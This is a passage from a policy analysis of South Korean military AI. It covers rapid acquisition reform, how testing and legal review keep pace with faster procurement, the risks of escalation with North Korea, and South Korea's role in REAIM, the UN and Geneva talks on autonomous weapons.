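Yang says much less about what should replace the present procedure. Won Joon Jang, who teaches defence technology and industry at Jeonbuk National University, has designed a replacement, building on a project commissioned by KRIT. *A Study on Establishing a Rapid Acquisition Process* (Jang, 2026) covers rapid acquisition, meaning procedures that buy and field technology faster than the normal multi-year weapons process.

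South Korea has been trying to speed up procurement since 2008. Seok, Park and Choi (2025), who work at the institute that runs much of the current scheme, recount the history in *Policy Suggestion for Institutional Development of Rapid Demonstration Program*. (This Park and this Choi are not the KIDA researchers.) The first programme aimed to field mature technology within three years, but few of its projects reached the troops, and critics complained that it had wasted tens of billions of won. In 2020 DAPA began buying civilian products for soldiers to try, with delivery due within six months. Few products could meet the deadline, and the trials rarely led to a lasting order. DAPA dropped these purchases, and since 2024 the scheme has funded only research and development.

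This history suggests that slowness is not the only problem. Six months is fast, but the programme still failed because nobody had committed to buying the product if the trial went well.

Jang finds the same gap today. Under the Rapid Pilot Project, a company has about two years to build a prototype, but the military decides whether it has a formal need for the product only after a successful trial. Under a second route, Rapid Requirements, the military decides this first, but Jang knows of no confirmed project that has used the route since it was created in 2023. Under either route, large orders after the first batches may have to go through the conventional process.

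Jang compared South Korea with the United States, Israel and Ukraine, and surveyed 58 people in July and August 2025. About 70 per cent thought the traditional system responded poorly to new commercial technology, and 94 per cent wanted reform. Respondents rated a dedicated budget as the highest priority for change (4.40 out of 5), followed by guaranteed purchase of successful prototypes (4.22).

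Of the 58 respondents, 42 came from industry, and companies like guaranteed purchases. But self-interest does not explain the general demand for reform, because the 16 outside experts felt more strongly about it (4.81) than the companies did (4.37). The respondents also complained that established defence firms dominate the rapid schemes. Yang's complaint about drones was the opposite, that large firms had been kept out, so a reform that satisfied him could easily annoy the respondents.

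Jang's proposed process has four stages:

1. Within 30 days, a military unit describes a problem, without specifying the technology, and officials invite companies to solve it.
2. Within 90 days, companies submit short proposals, the best ones present their ideas to a panel that includes military users, and the winners sign contracts.
3. Within two years, the companies build prototypes and improve them with a designated test unit. AI developers receive military data and feedback from users.
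4. Between the second and fifth years, the unit that raised the problem receives a small number of the finished product. The company keeps upgrading it and looks for bigger orders from the rest of the military, the police or foreign buyers.

A new organisation modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which Jang provisionally calls K-DIU, would run the process. The best feature of the process is that a particular unit is waiting for the product from the start. Its weak point is the end of the fourth stage, where full-scale production can still go through the existing acquisition system. A successful drone could therefore reach one brigade in two years, then wait in the same system as a battle tank before full-scale production. DAPA is drafting a law to create a new route for commercial technology. Whether that route covers large orders will matter more than whether officials sign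 the first contract in 90 days or 120.

In *US DoD AI Strategy and Its Implication for ROK*, So Jeong Kim, a senior researcher at the Institute for National Security Strategy, treats the Pentagon's long-term planning and ethical principles as a model, as well as its buying methods. She urges South Korea to write a national strategy for defence AI and train more specialists. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has upheld its principles in its recent haste.

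### What speed can cost

Goussac and Boulanin accept that ordinary procurement is too slow for AI. But they object that states also use procurement to check that a weapon works and is lawful, and that a government in a hurry may cut those checks along with the paperwork.

Faster procurement puts testing at risk first. Engineers can expect a conventional missile to behave the same way each time under the same conditions. A machine-learning system is harder to verify. Trials give only a partial picture of how it might fail, and its developers may not be able to find out why it did. Shortening the trials therefore leaves the buyer with even less evidence and more dependent on the seller's claims.

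The second is legal review, which Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for a new weapon. As Goussac and Boulanin point out, the article does not define "new", so it does not settle the question Park left open about software updates. If the review comes too late, the state may already have paid for a weapon its soldiers cannot lawfully use.

The countries Jang takes as models have not clearly solved either problem. Ukrainian units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online market run by Brave1, a state platform for defence technology. The products reportedly must pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. The American Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using the kind of flexible contracting Jang recommends. Pentagon rules still require rigorous testing, but Goussac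 and Boulanin could not establish how officials apply them on such a schedule. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any tests were skipped. Jang's four stages include field trials of usefulness and readiness, but no step for legal review.

Goussac and Boulanin think a state can build the checks into a faster process. It can use early talks with suppliers to ask whether the military needs AI for the job at all. It can name an official to answer for approving each round of updates. It can keep its own testers or hire independent ones, and Britain has begun a pilot platform that compares AI models against defence standards. Governments should also publish the error rates they will accept and the tests they will run. This could save time, because companies would design for those requirements from the start instead of rebuilding a product after it fails. The proposals are sensible, but the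 report has no example of a country that has done them all and still bought quickly.

South Korea could start by basing the checks for each update on what the update changes. An update that improves battery life might need only a short automated test. One that lets a drone recognise a new kind of target, or finish an attack after losing its link, should go through full trials and a new legal review. This would address much of Yang's complaint about certification and provide a way to decide which updates need another review, which Park's rules lack.

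Mass production makes this kind of testing more affordable, since one set of trials can cover 10,000 identical drones. It also makes the trials more important, because any fault they miss will be in all 10,000.

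## Escalation with North Korea and South Korea's part in international talks

If South Korea buys AI faster, the software will reach the command posts and missile units facing North Korea sooner. KIDA researcher Suon Choi thinks this could make a war more likely or harder to contain. In her March 2026 brief, she describes three ways this could happen and argues that South Korea should respond partly by leading work on international standards.

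### Errors, lost time and fragile networks

Choi first argues that imperfect AI makes predictions less certain, so a government may escalate without meaning to. For example, software might mistake a North Korean exercise for preparations to launch missiles. If South Korea put its own missile units on alert in response, North Korean commanders would see the alert without knowing that a mistake had caused it.

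An enemy can also cause such errors deliberately. In his May 2026 column on the Iran war, Yang reported widespread GPS jamming and false data, and argued that misleading an opponent's judgement can matter more than destroying its forces. If North Korea fed false data to South Korean software to hide a missile unit, it could not be sure that the software would miss the launcher rather than falsely warn of an attack.

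Choi also worries that AI lets commanders decide faster, so fighting can begin sooner and governments have less chance to talk first. This would be true even if the software made no mistakes. Each side's system could correctly detect that the other was preparing to fight, and neither government would have time to find out that the other was only reacting.

The last route to escalation is an electronic attack, which can disrupt the networks that connect AI weapons. The more a force depends on one network, the more damage an attack on a central hub does, and the upgraded allied command network could become such a hub. North Korea might intend only a limited attack, such as jamming one headquarters, but South Korea or the United States might mistake it for the start of an attempt to disable their whole command system and hit back harder.

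That problem is older than AI, since any centralised command system has it. AI makes it worse if officers come to depend on the software. The armed forces could reduce the risk by keeping backup links and practising without the software.

Choi thinks it is too early to say whether AI will benefit the attacker or the defender, because the same programs can pick targets for an invasion or for a defence against one.

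### How better targeting could lead to nuclear use

South Korea expects AI to make its three-axis system a stronger deterrent, partly by speeding up strikes before launch, which the military calls the Kill Chain. Choi argues that it could also have the opposite effect, in roughly these steps:

1. AI helps South Korea find and track North Korean missiles, and shortens the time between finding one and striking it.
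2. North Korea's leaders come to believe that South Korea could destroy their nuclear weapons on the ground or shoot them down after launch.
3. In a crisis, they think they have little time to decide and may lose any weapons they do not use.
4. They use nuclear weapons earlier than they otherwise would have.

The second step depends on what North Korea believes about the Kill Chain. Even a Kill Chain that worked badly could provoke an early launch if South Korea had convinced North Korea that it was effective.

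A hypothetical example shows how AI could increase the pressure on North Korea to fire first. Suppose North Korea has 100 missiles and South Korea can intercept 80 per cent of those launched. If North Korea fires first, 20 get through. If it waits and South Korea destroys 80 on the ground, only four of the remaining 20 get through. If AI helps South Korea destroy 95 on the ground, only one gets through, compared with the same 20 if North Korea fires first.

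Better interception would lower both results by the same proportion, so it would not make firing first relatively more attractive. Choi treats strikes before launch and interception together, but on this arithmetic the AI that finds launchers is the more dangerous of the two. (The sum assumes that South Korea has enough interceptors. If it might run out, North Korea would have another reason to fire everything at once.)

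Firing first would still bring retaliation from South Korea and the United States, so North Korea would have reason to do it only if its leaders thought an attack was coming anyway. The nuclear case therefore depends on the other dangers Choi describes. A false alarm or a misread jamming attack could convince the leaders that an attack was coming, and a faster crisis would leave less time to correct the mistake.

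Choi describes how AI could lead to escalation but offers no data. She cites no war game or past incident in which AI changed a decision about nuclear weapons, and no evidence of how North Korea's leaders see South Korean AI. They had reason to fear a strike on their missiles before AI was involved, so it is hard to say how much AI adds to that fear. Her argument is still good enough to justify precautions with little downside, such as better crisis communications, but not enough by itself to justify abandoning AI in the Kill Chain.

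Choi also thinks AI could make the border safer. AI monitoring of the Demilitarized Zone could supply accurate data and reduce false alarms that might set off a retaliatory strike. It could also check both sides' compliance with their agreements without human inspections, which often cause political friction. To reduce its own false alarms, South Korea needs only good software and time to check the results. Verifying an agreement is harder, because North Korea would have to trust pictures from South Korean cameras, and Choi does not explain why it would.

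### Yang's two views of speed

Yang shares Choi's worry about time. As AI takes a larger part in decisions, he writes, people have less time to intervene, until the machines on each side are reacting to each other. He calls this the "paradox of speed". The slowness of human judgement used to act as a kind of safety device, and it is now disappearing. His example is the Strait of Hormuz, where he says AI detection combined with automated responses repeatedly raised the risk that a local clash would spread, though he does not describe a particular clash.

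Yet the first of the same column's five proposals is to rebuild command and control around AI, because the side that decides faster will probably win. The fifth is to make controlling AI and its speed part of a new deterrence strategy. Yang does not explain how the armed forces could do both.

The military could speed up some decisions and slow down others. Software could share radar data or assign an interceptor to a drone as fast as possible, while any strike on North Korean territory would wait for a second commander's approval. This would keep the human delay where a mistake could start a war, but in the Kill Chain this is also where the military most wants to save minutes. Yang's two aims are compatible in defence against drones, but he would have to choose between them in strikes before launch.

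### What Choi recommends

Choi wants South Korea and the United States to agree on safeguards for AI in their combined command, including shared protocols to avoid escalation. She also wants crisis communications between Seoul, Washington and Pyongyang where possible. She recommends designing military AI to calm crises, and gives border monitoring as an example. Finally, she wants South Korea to use its strength in AI to set international standards, which would indirectly pressure North Korea to follow basic safety norms. She would also put the subject on the agenda of any future talks between the two Koreas.

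The agreement with Washington is the most practical of these, since only one ally has to agree. Choi does not say what the protocols should contain. A reasonable start would be a rule on who must approve a strike before launch, and on what evidence.

The claim that international standards would put pressure on North Korea is the least convincing part of the argument. A government that has endured years of sanctions to keep its nuclear weapons is unlikely to change its software because other countries have signed a statement. The standards would probably do more good by restraining South Korea and its allies, whose AI creates the danger in Choi's nuclear case.

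### Why a middle power might lead

Sangmin Shim, a research fellow at the Asan Institute, called for South Korean leadership in a column published on 17 February 2023, the day after the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) ended in The Hague. The column, which also raised questions about responsibility, does not give the institute's official view.

In 2019, a UN group of government experts published 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including that international humanitarian law applies and that people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. The talks then made little progress. One group of states wanted comprehensive international regulation, while the United States, Britain and some other advanced countries feared that too much regulation would hold back research. Shim thought that middle powers committed to neither side could find rules acceptable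 to both. Shim saw South Korea and the Netherlands, which jointly hosted the summit, as good candidates because both supported a rules-based order, and South Korea also had a strong technology industry and understood the subject.

South Korea is not entirely neutral in international talks on military AI. It is an American ally with a large arms industry and a hostile neighbour, so it has much the same reasons as the United States to avoid tight restrictions. That could help it persuade other countries that build weapons, but states that want a ban may doubt its impartiality.

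In 2018, foreign scholars boycotted joint research with KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, because of its work on defence AI. Shim says they wrongly believed that KAIST was developing killer robots. Shim concluded from the boycott that South Korea should help to write the rules, so that it could keep developing the technology while answering foreign concerns.

This meets only part of what the critics wanted. That March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to the South Korean government about KAIST, asking how people would keep meaningful control over identifying, selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted a national law to prevent the development of fully autonomous weapons, and work towards a binding treaty. South Korea can improve its reputation by hosting summits without passing such a law or working towards a treaty.

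### From The Hague to A Coruña

South Korea did much of what Shim hoped it would. More than 50 countries endorsed a "Call to Action" at the 2023 summit. In September 2024 South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain, and more than 60 countries endorsed the result, REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* (2024).

The Blueprint's supporters bridged the split by agreeing both that responsibility can never pass to machines and that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. They also encouraged effective legal review procedures. For Korea, the most important passage calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that control beyond the launch order to the warning and intelligence systems a leader relies on.

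Park wrote his rules for the Global Commission on REAIM. Its co-chair, Byung-se Yun, praised South Korea's "balanced leadership role" in an article that HCSS republished. He expected the commission to recommend an international framework by the end of 2025.

In its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, South Korea repeated several of the Blueprint's principles almost word for word, including the one on nuclear weapons. It called REAIM an "incubator" for ideas and said governance should proceed step by step. It argued that binding rules would be "premature" without a common understanding of what responsible military AI is, and that too much attention to risk could stifle innovation. The submission excludes lethal autonomous weapons, on which South Korea negotiates separately in Geneva. On other military AI issues, South Korea was by then close to the position that Shim had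 attributed to the United States and Britain.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its central question was how to turn principles into practice, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). Particle News' *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit* reported that 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the outcome at the time. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including South Korea but not the United States, China or North Korea. That is still far fewer than the number that endorsed the Seoul text.

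REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) is more practical than its predecessor. It calls on states to build testing into procurement, conduct legal reviews, keep records that investigators can follow, and train operators before they use a system. Two points bear directly on Choi's brief. The document says states should consider crisis-communication arrangements to reduce unintended escalation, which is close to her first recommendation. It does not, however, repeat the Blueprint's passage on human control over nuclear weapons. The principle has not lapsed, because the document builds on the Blueprint in general terms, but South Korea would have had good reason to want it restated.

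### Do voluntary texts achieve anything?

Manoj Harjani, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), doubted that the Seoul text would change much. In *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), he pointed out that it had no implementation guidance, oversight institution or funding. Few countries have the staff to carry out legal reviews of new weapons, and AI makes these reviews harder because it is a general technology that can be part of almost any system. Harjani wanted each of the five host countries to lead a working group on one issue, and the countries that had endorsed the text to fund the Global Commission so that it could support this work.

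Harjani also answered his own objection, arguing that shared norms may be the only restraint available because a binding agreement may not come soon, or at all. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders said that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but he thought the statement still mattered. South Korea and the Netherlands had also put ideas from REAIM into a UN resolution, which let more countries discuss them.

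On 30 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a version of that resolution for the third year running. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), 171 states supported it, and it now provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. Nearly four times as many states supported it as have endorsed the A Coruña text. But voting for a dialogue is easier than accepting a list of duties, so the vote is weak evidence of what those states will do.

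The A Coruña text supplies some of the guidance Harjani found lacking, but it still provides no funding and does not require progress reports. South Korea could make its leadership more credible by acting first. Without needing another country's consent, it could, for example, publish how it reviews AI weapons or put the testing requirements into the defence AI law now before parliament.

### South Korea in Geneva

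The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. They work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. South Korea has consistently defended this forum. Its *Working paper* (2025) calls the convention's expert group the most appropriate place to develop rules and warns against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion".

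On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. The elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cited anonymous sources who said that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten the text in the last 15 hours and removed language requiring AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. Austria complained publicly of last-minute deletions by a few delegations, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to exercise human control.

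The following week, diplomats met to prepare for the convention's November conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, South Korea's delegate wanted the talks to stay within the convention and include all major states, and warned that competing efforts elsewhere would weaken the result. The delegate did not ask for a binding treaty, or even for negotiations. By contrast, Brazil recalled a statement it had made for 47 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the agreed elements, according to the United Nations transcript of the general debate. Russia saw no need for new restrictions.

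On 21 November, the conference agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether they would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The outcome is close to what South Korea asked for in September, since the talks continue in the same forum with the major powers still taking part.

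There is a sensible case for this position, because a treaty that Russia, China and North Korea ignored would restrict South Korea without restricting its likely enemies. But if South Korea supports only what every major power accepts, it gives those powers a veto over its policy and does little of the bridging that Shim had in mind. A middle power could at least propose compromise wording and make the large states explain why they reject it.

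South Korea could propose in Geneva how states should review weapons that have been modified. France and the United States both said in September that the group there still had to work this out. If South Korea buys AI faster, it will need a domestic test for which software updates require a new legal review, so proposing one in Geneva would serve its own forces as well as the talks.

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what worries Choi, including software that only recommends a strike to an officer. Such software can still shorten a crisis and frighten North Korea into acting early, and the only current international texts that deal with it are voluntary.
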